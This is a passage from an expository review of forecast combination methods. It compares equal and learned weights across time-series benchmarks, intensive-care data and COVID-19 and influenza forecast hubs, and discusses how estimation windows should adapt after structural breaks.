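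For point forecasts, the median was the best of all eight methods on seven datasets, and the linear stacker was best on only three. This is consistent with the head-to-head record because linear weights, greedy selection and multi-layer stacking often produce similar forecasts, so they split the first places on the datasets where learning works.

Learned weights had an advantage even with only two of the five validation windows, where multi-layer stacking did best and the linear stacker came second. Nonlinear stackers gained the most from extra windows, as expected of methods with more to learn. Choosing a single model worked best with one window, which Bosch and colleagues interpret as a sign that older data are a poorer guide to test performance.

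They also repeated the quantile test after removing the five strongest base models, including Chronos-Bolt. The linear stacker's gain over the median fell from 5.3% to 2.2%, and the gain from weights based on validation scores fell from 3.7% to 0.6%. One likely reason is that the remaining six models were more similar in accuracy, which leaves less to gain from unequal weights. Multi-layer stacking kept almost all of its advantage, with a relative loss of 0.947. The test also addresses the concern that Chronos-Bolt may have trained on some of the benchmark's series, since learned weights still beat the median without it.

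### Does the design favour learned weights?

The table compares the best method from each category, which Bosch and colleagues chose by average rank on the test data. This favours categories with many methods. If the methods in a category were independent and differed only by luck, the best of 18 would score about 1.8 standard deviations above the category's average, and the best of two about 0.6. The 18 linear stackers are closely related, so the real bias is smaller, but the linear results probably still look a little better than what a forecaster would have got by choosing one stacker in advance.

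This bias cannot explain the whole advantage. The three greedy methods differ only in how many steps they take, so choosing the best of them should make little difference. Greedy selection also matched the linear stacker on point forecasts. Multi-layer stacking was the only method in its category, and Bosch and colleagues fixed its 14 inputs before running any experiments.

The choice of datasets matters more. Bosch and colleagues kept only series with at least eight times as many observations as the forecast horizon, to have enough data to train both the base models and the stackers. A quarterly series with a four-quarter horizon needs only 32 observations to qualify, but most of the datasets contain dozens or hundreds of related series. The results therefore provide little evidence about the case of an economist with one series and 40 quarters.

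The benchmark also uses the median rather than the mean as its reference. The median ignores extreme forecasts, which helps when a model in the pool sometimes fails badly. Because the median represents the simple averages, the mean must have ranked no better overall, so strictly equal weights would probably have lost by at least as much.

Bosch and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the forecast combination puzzle. The results do show that equal weights don't always beat learned ones. But they are consistent with the usual explanation of the puzzle, because the winning methods estimated few weights from many forecast errors.

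### Combining pretrained models

Forecasters increasingly combine pretrained models. Much of this work uses GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. In June 2026 the software company Datadog took first place on it with a learned combination. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which applies the FFORMA approach to ten pretrained models. Boosted trees compute weights for each input window from features such as its autocorrelation and seasonality, with twenty separate sets of trees for different frequencies and horizons.

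The average weights were far from equal. Five of the ten models were versions of Datadog's own Toto, and together they received 39% of the weight, compared with 50% in a simple average. Chronos-2 received 32% instead of 10%. First place does not show how much the unequal weights helped, because a simple average of the same ten models might also have ranked highly.

By contrast, Thierry and Rochet (2026), in *TW3Cast*, used equal weights in every combination and used their data to choose which models to include. For each of the 97 tasks, they scored candidates on roughly 100 to 600 windows from the end of the training data, and fixed the choice before evaluating on the test data. The system uses a combination of two to four models for 54 tasks and a single specialised model for 16. For the other 27, it uses the winner of a contest between public models, and that winner can also be a combination.

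On September 14, 2026, the system ranked third of 130 entries on point forecasts, with an average rank of 19.4 across tasks, compared with 33.8 for the best public model it draws on. A leading system can therefore use equal weights. But the result doesn't show how equal weights compare with learned ones, because Thierry and Rochet also fine-tuned many of the models on the benchmark's training data. Leaderboard positions also change quickly. A fine-tuned version of Toto fell from second in June to 23rd by mid-September.

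*REATS* (2026) trains a language model to set the weights, first by imitation and then with a reward based on the combination's squared error. On eight datasets, its combinations of pretrained forecasting models had an average squared error 13.3% lower than combinations whose weights minimised the validation error. They did better on all eight datasets, and the advantage tended to grow as the pool expanded from two models to eight. However, the validation-based weights are also learned, so this result compares two ways of learning weights, and a simple average could also have beaten the validation-based weights.

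*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) is more cautious about weights that change with the input. They can become unstable when the signal that sets them is noisy or when conditions differ from those in training. The survey leaves open whether they can consistently beat choosing one model with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Shared weights or separate ones?

Most combinations use the same weights for every series in a dataset, according to *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting* (2025). Sharing weights has the advantage that every series contributes errors to the same few estimates, but no series gets the weights that suit it best.

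Suppose a forecaster has N series, two base forecasts for each and T past errors per series. The best weight on forecast A varies between series, with mean μ and variance s². Let V be the error variance at the best weights, and D the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' errors, both the same for every series. If the errors are independent, each approach adds approximately this much to V:

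equal weights: D(μ − ½)² + Ds²

separate learned weights: V/T

shared learned weights: Ds² + V/(NT)

Equal and shared weights are both the same for every series, so the term Ds² appears for both. Shared weights therefore beat equal ones only if D(μ − ½)² exceeds V/(NT), which means the average of the best weights must be far enough from one half to justify estimating it.

The next table assumes 50 series and uses the values from the 40-quarter example, where V is 3.33, D is 6 and T is 20.

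| Mean of the best weights | Standard deviation | Equal | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Sharing weights across series almost eliminates estimation error, so it resolves the puzzle when one model is better across the whole dataset, as in the top row. In the third row, the best weights are close to equal in every series, so pooling cannot produce a gain. When the best weights differ widely between series, most of the possible gain comes from separate weights, and each series again needs enough errors of its own to estimate them. The forecaster then has to decide how finely to divide the data.

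Pooling also helps less when the series move together. Suppose that, between any two series, the errors of the best combination have a correlation of 0.3, and so do the differences between the two forecasts' errors. The products of these two quantities, which determine the learned weight, then have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so 1,000 series contain about as much information about the weight as 11 independent ones. A large collection of economic series that all fall in the same recession may therefore provide less evidence than its size suggests.

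### Separate weights for each medical variable

In *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) use intensive-care records to show how the choice between shared and separate weights depends on the data. They forecast 94 variables, including heart rate, laboratory results and drug doses, over the next 24 hours. They used five databases and 14 models, ranging from repeating the last value to pretrained networks. They learned the weights on one group of patients and tested them on another, using the same weights for all patients and hours.

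The table shows the average change in mean squared error relative to the best single model. For each variable, the ranking method weights the models in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, from best to worst.

| Method | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Equal weights on the five best models overall | −4.9% |
| Equal weights on the five best models for each variable | −7.0% |
| Ranking method on all 14 models, for each variable | −7.9% |
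| Learned weights, shared by all variables | −7.1% |
| Learned weights for each variable, negative weights allowed | −4.9% |
| Learned weights for each variable, non-negative and summing to one | −9.2% |
| The same, pulled towards the ranking method | −8.7% |

Choosing different models for each variable improved equal weights by 2.1 percentage points. Before the test, Fracarolli and Riezler selected the method in the last row, which beat the best method without fitted weights by another 0.8 points. Much of the benefit of learning therefore came from deciding which models to use, which supports Thierry and Rochet's decision to use their data for that.

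Allowing negative weights removed almost half of the gain from learning separate weights. The base models' errors were highly correlated (0.82 to 0.87 on average), and some variables had very few observations. In a preliminary test on one database, the combination with negative weights did 14.5% worse than the best single model. In the final test, on a different database, it did 1.8% worse.

The amount of data also affected whether separate weights did better than shared ones. In the preliminary tests, the forecasters had only half the validation patients for learning weights, and shared weights did better on two of the five databases. With all the validation patients, separate weights did better on all five. The two tests also used different patients for scoring, so the extra data may not explain the whole change.

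On the smallest database, from a hospital in Mannheim, the gain from separate weights ranged from 1.2% to 11.2%, depending on which half of the patients supplied the errors. The pull towards the ranking method was designed for such cases, so it is strongest for variables with few observations and almost disappears for those with thousands. It improved results on every database in the preliminary tests. In the final test, where the weights were learned from twice as much data, it improved results only on the Mannheim database.

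Equal weights did worst when one model was much better than the rest. Fracarolli and Riezler later added a tree-based model that beat all the others on average. An equal-weight combination of all 15 models had an average error 0.5% higher than the new model alone, while learned weights for each variable reduced the error by 4.8%. On one of the five databases, the improvement from learned weights was not statistically significant.

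### When the history of each series is short

Learning from many series cannot fully make up for a lack of information about each one. The neural network in *The Simulacrum* is a useful test because it learns from unlimited simulated series. On real data, its learned combination of ARIMA and exponential smoothing competed with an equal-weight average of two networks, each trained on one of those model types.

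| Dataset | Series on which the learned combination won |
|---|---|
| M4, yearly | 50.7% |
| M4, quarterly | 50.3% |
| Tourism, yearly | 59.1% |
| Tourism, quarterly | 52.9% |
| M1, yearly | 48.2% |
| M1, quarterly | 54.9% |

The comparison counts wins without measuring their size, so a method could win half the time and still have a lower average error. The results also reflect more than the choice of weights, because the learned method forecasts directly instead of weighting the two networks' forecasts. Even so, the near-even split on the M4 data resembles Elliott and Liao's result for survey forecasters. The network was trained on a vast number of simulated series, but its forecast for each real series still depended on that series' own short history.

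## Do the best weights change over time?

An expanding window keeps every past error, so a forecast from ten years ago counts as much towards the weights as one from last quarter. This makes the best use of a short record if the base forecasts' relative accuracy is stable, but if a different forecast has since become the more accurate one, the old errors bias the weights towards the forecast that used to be better.

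### Two places to drop old data

A forecaster can drop old data when fitting the base models, when learning the weights, or both.

| | Weights from all stored errors | Weights from recent errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Base models fitted to all data** | Suits a stable series and a stable ranking of the models | Suits stable models whose relative accuracy changes |
| **Base models fitted to recent data** | Suits a changing series to which the models adapt about equally well | Suits changes in both, but leaves the least data for each |

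If the relationship between inflation and unemployment shifts, a regression fitted to all the data makes biased forecasts. Giving the regression less weight reduces its effect on the combined forecast, but refitting it on recent data can correct the model. A forecaster who shortens the fitting window should also recompute the stored errors with the shorter window, because the old errors come from a model no longer in use. For surveys and other people's forecasts, the forecaster can change only the window used to estimate the weights.

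### Ways to favour recent errors

Bates and Granger's formulas can be applied to just the last ν errors, or to all the errors with older ones discounted, for example by counting each squared error 0.9 times as much as the one after it. An error from seven quarters ago then counts about half as much as the latest one. In a long record, this discount makes the estimated mean squared errors about as noisy as a plain average of the latest 19 squared errors.

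Diebold and Pauly (1987), in *Structural change and the combination of forecasts*, let the coefficients of the combining regression change over time. The weights can follow a smooth curve, such as a polynomial in time, or drift at random. In a common version of random drift, each period's weights equal the previous period's plus a small random change. The assumed size of that change controls how quickly old errors lose influence, and setting it to zero gives the ordinary expanding-window regression.

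Weights can also switch between regimes, such as recessions and expansions. *The combination of forecasts using changing weights* (1994) tests both abrupt switches and gradual transitions, and reports smaller out-of-sample squared errors in two examples, in some cases much smaller. But the forecaster has to learn each regime's weights from only part of the record.

### When the better forecast changes halfway through

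Suppose the forecaster again has 20 one-quarter errors for each of two base models, from quarters 21 to 40, but now the two models' errors are uncorrelated. Through quarter 30, A's errors have a variance of 3 and B's have a variance of 6. From quarter 31 on, A's variance is 6 and B's is 3. Inverse-MSE weights are optimal when errors are uncorrelated, so the best weight on A falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The table shows A's weight under each method if the past squared errors match these variances.

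| Latest error | Expanding window | Last 8 errors | Discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 30 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Quarter 34 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Quarter 38 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Quarter 40 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The rolling window reaches the new optimum after eight quarters, while the expanding window has moved only halfway to it after ten. But weights learned from eight errors are noisier. The next table includes that noise in the expected squared error for quarter 41, assuming normal and independent errors.

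| Weights | Accuracy switched after quarter 30 | No switch |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 2.38 | 2.09 |
| Last 8 errors | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Discount of 0.9 | 2.21 | 2.12 |
| Equal | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Optimal, if known | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Of the four practical methods, the expanding window is the best when there is no switch and the worst when there is one. Discounting comes close to the best in both cases. Equal weights do almost as well as the two adaptive methods after the switch, and at quarter 34 they would have been more accurate than all three sets of learned weights.

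### How much old data to keep after a break

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that discarding all data from before a sudden change, or break, is often a mistake. Old data bias the estimates but also make them less noisy, so keeping some old data can lower the squared error.

Their simplest case is a regression with one normally distributed predictor, which has mean zero and variance ω². The coefficient changes from β₁ to β₂, and the noise variance σ² stays the same. If the forecaster uses v₁ observations from before the break and v₂ from after it, v in total, the expected squared error is

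σ² + ω²(β₁ − β₂)² × v₁(v₁ + 2)/(v(v + 2)) + σ²/(v − 2).

The middle term is the error from bias, which rises with v₁, and the last term is the error from estimation noise, which falls as v₁ rises. The table shows their sum when there are ten observations since the break and both variances are 1.

| Older observations kept | Coefficient changes by 0.3 | By 0.5 | By 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
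| 5 | 0.089 | 0.111 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.328 |
| 20 | 0.077 | 0.150 | 0.494 |
| 30 | 0.078 | 0.169 | 0.598 |

After a small break, the forecaster should keep about 20 old observations, and even keeping 30 is much better than keeping none. After a large break, old data do far more harm than good. Old data are also more useful when the noise variance was lower before the break than after it.

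The formula also applies to combination weights, because learning the weight on one of two forecasts is a regression with one predictor. In the example with the switch, regression weights give an expected squared error of 2.38 when estimated from all 20 errors and 2.25 when estimated from only the ten since the switch, which is exactly what equal weights give.

Forecasters rarely know the size or date of a break, so Pesaran and Timmermann proposed choosing the window by its past out-of-sample accuracy. The forecaster reserves the last quarter of the sample, tries each possible starting date, and makes one-step forecasts of the reserved observations with a window that expands from that date. For the live forecast, the forecaster uses the window whose starting date gave the lowest squared error. Alternatively, the forecaster can average the forecasts from every window, with equal or inverse-MSE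 weights.

Pesaran and Timmermann compared these methods in 5,000 simulations of a series with 100 observations. If the series had a break, it came at the midpoint. The table shows squared errors relative to those from using all the data.

| Change at the midpoint | Data since estimated break | Window chosen by past errors | Equal average of windows | Inverse-MSE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
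| Small change in a coefficient | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Large change in a coefficient | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Noise becomes four times as large | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

Adapting to breaks raises the squared error by only 1% to 3% if there is no break, and can halve it if there is a large one. When only the noise changes, using the full sample is best.

Choosing a window by past errors works less well after a recent break. With a large break at observation 75, this method had a relative error of 0.56, compared with 0.40 for using only the data since the estimated break. It required 25 observations for testing and at least ten for fitting, so every available window included data from before the break.

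### Averaging over several windows

Pesaran and Pick's *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* derives exact results for the equally weighted average of forecasts from different estimation windows, for a series that fluctuates around a constant mean until the mean shifts. The next table follows from these results for 100 observations, ten of them since the shift. It gives the size of the shift in standard deviations of the noise, which has a variance of 1.

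| Shift in the mean | All data | Average of windows | Data since shift, date known | Data since shift, date estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.48 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

Averaging is most useful for moderate shifts, which are large enough to cause bias but too small to date reliably. It reduces the squared error by 4% for a shift of 0.4 and by 13% for a shift of 0.75. A shift of 1.0 is easier to find, so estimating its date works better. If there is no shift, averaging raises the squared error by less than 1%.

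The gains were much smaller in real data. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices, using data through November 2008. Averaging over windows had a root mean squared error about 3% lower than using only data since the last estimated break, and the difference was statistically significant for eight or nine of the 20 indices, depending on the version. Its error was at most 0.2% lower than that of a plain expanding window, and that difference was not significant for any index. Weekly returns are so hard to predict that the choice of window hardly matters.

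These results concern windows for fitting a model, but a forecaster can apply the same idea to combination weights by learning one set from all the errors, another from the last 20 and a third from the last 10, then averaging the three sets. Every set uses the latest errors, so the average mildly discounts older ones.

### Drifting weights in simulations and stock returns

*Predictive gains from forecast combinations using time varying model weights* (Ravazzolo, van Dijk and Verbeek, 2007) compares fixed regression weights, regression weights updated with an expanding window, and weights that drift at random. It simulates an outcome as a weighted sum of two series, each with its own forecasting model, and tests the combinations on 120 periods.

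When the importance of the two series never changed, drifting weights did no better than fixed ones. When their importance reversed once, at the start of the test, expanding-window weights and drifting weights were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the other combinations. Drifting weights clearly outperformed expanding-window weights only after a second shift, which partly undid the first. An expanding window can therefore recover from a single break if enough new errors follow it, but after repeated breaks it averages over conditions that no longer apply.

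Ravazzolo and colleagues also combined two models of monthly returns on the S&P 500. One used economic and financial indicators, and the other used only the time of year, following the saying "sell in May and go away". Each did better in some periods than others, and drifting weights gave the most accurate combinations.

### COVID-19 cases and deaths

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is a harder test because its researchers had to choose weights while conditions were changing. From 2020, it collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from many teams and combined them for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) compared equal weights (an "untrained" ensemble, in epidemiologists' terms) with weights learned from recent performance (a "trained"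 ensemble).

The forecasts gave several percentiles for each state, one to four weeks ahead. Ray and colleagues scored each team by its relative loss, a form of quantile loss divided by the loss of a baseline that repeats the latest value. They made each team's weight proportional to exp(−θ × relative loss) and chose θ each week to minimise the combination's loss over the training window. θ is the only parameter to estimate, however many teams there are, and setting it to zero gives equal weights.

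During development, up to April 2021, they tried training windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks as well as the full history. Windows of 8 to 12 weeks seemed slightly better than 4 weeks or the full history. This was a weak test of an expanding window, because the Hub had existed for only about a year. The 4-week window was also at a disadvantage at long horizons, because it included only one week of four-week-ahead forecasts with known outcomes.

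Ray and colleagues then settled on one method and tested it, without changing it, from May 2021 to March 2022. It took the ten teams that had performed best over the latest 12 weeks and combined their forecasts with a weighted median. For deaths, learned weights beat the equally weighted median of all teams in nearly every week. For cases, learned weights had done better than that median during development but did worse in the test.

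The difference came mainly from how stable the teams' rankings were. Two teams forecast deaths well throughout, and recent case counts gave advance warning of changes in deaths. Cases had no comparable leading indicator. In July 2021, only one team predicted the rapid rise of the Delta wave, so its recent record became the best and its weight rose. It then predicted continued growth as the wave faded, and within weeks it had the worst score. The same thing happened to another team in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

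Ray and colleagues also examined forecasts made in the week before a local peak, covering 159 peaks in cases and 146 in deaths. For cases, learned weights gave more accurate forecasts than equal weights for the peak week but overshot by much more in the weeks after. For deaths, the two gave about equally accurate forecasts.

A shorter window would not have solved this problem. The forecaster learns which team predicted a rise only after the rise has happened, and the next turning point may arrive before the new weights have helped. Ray and colleagues also calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight and found that they correlated only weakly with the next week's. Some of this variation must be noise, because weights fitted to a single week's outcomes will overfit them, but the weak correlation suggests that no choice of window would have worked well for forecasting cases.

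Limiting the weights worked better. In a later analysis of the same data, capping each team's weight at 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the case forecasts, mostly near peaks. For deaths, a cap of 0.3 made little difference because the weights rarely became that large. The Hub had adopted learned weights for deaths in November 2021 and added a cap of 0.3 in January 2022. By then, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, it had dropped case forecasts more than one week ahead from its main combination because they were too unreliable.

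The method did worse than equal weights for both cases and deaths when Ray and colleagues applied it to European countries. About half the European teams covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best teams overall left many countries with few forecasts to combine.

### Influenza hospital admissions

In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) applied the capped weights to three seasons of CDC influenza forecasts, with training windows of two, four and six weeks. The table shows the loss of the weighted median divided by the loss of the equally weighted median, so numbers below 1 mean the learned weights did better.

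| Season | National: 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | States: 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2023–24 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 2024–25 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A six-week window performed best nationally in 2023–24 and worst in 2024–25, when admissions had several peaks and changed quickly. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows suit volatile seasons and long ones stable seasons. Choosing a window this way requires knowing in advance which kind of season is coming, so they conclude that the equally weighted median may be the best choice for now.

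The results for states are more encouraging, as two-week weights beat equal weights in all three seasons, by 3% to 13%. Each week supplies errors from many states, which reduces the noise in a short window. But three seasons is a small sample, and the two-week window stood out only after several alternatives were compared.

The weighted mean was riskier than the weighted median. With a two-week window, it gave the best national result of 2024–25, a relative loss of 0.80. But in 2022–23, its national loss was 2.3 to 3.6 times that of the equally weighted median, depending on the window. Frutos and colleagues did not test an expanding window. They also could not carry errors over between seasons, because the participating models changed each year.

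### When to drop old errors

An expanding window is the better default when the record is short and there is no specific reason to think the forecasts' relative accuracy has changed. If an economist has 20 quarterly errors and keeps only the last eight, the weights become much noisier, and the change this guards against may not have happened. Dropping old errors does less harm when there are many related series. In Bosch and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, learned weights still beat the median with only two of the five validation windows.

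The formula for two forecasts gives a rough rule for when a change is large enough to matter. Suppose there are n₁ errors from before a possible change and n₂ since. As before, V is the error variance at the best weights and D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' errors. If neither variance changed, dropping the old errors reduces the expected squared error when the best weight has moved by more than about

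√(V/D × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

This is the standard error of the difference between weights learned separately from the two periods. In the example with the switch, it is 0.21 after ten quarters, and the true change is 0.33. But the forecaster sees only an estimated change, which will exceed one standard error about a third of the time even if the best weights have not changed. Waiting for an estimated change of about two standard errors is therefore sensible, especially after searching many possible dates for the change.

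A known cause is stronger evidence that the best weights have changed than a run of bad forecasts. If a team has rebuilt its model, for example, the old version's errors are a poor guide to the new one's. The same applies when a statistical agency redefines the series, or when a policy change breaks a relationship that only some of the models rely on. The forecaster can then drop the affected errors without waiting for a long new record, and use equal weights until one accumulates. In the example, regression weights learned only from errors since the switch beat weights learned from the full record after six quarters, but take more than ten quarters to beat equal weights.

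If the forecasts' ranking keeps reversing, as it did for COVID-19 cases, the forecaster should cap the weights or pull them towards equality instead of shortening the window. If the ranking changes slowly, discounting older forecasts is safer than dropping them at a cut-off. The forecaster can choose the discount with the same inner expanding window used to choose λ, and the candidates should include not discounting at all.
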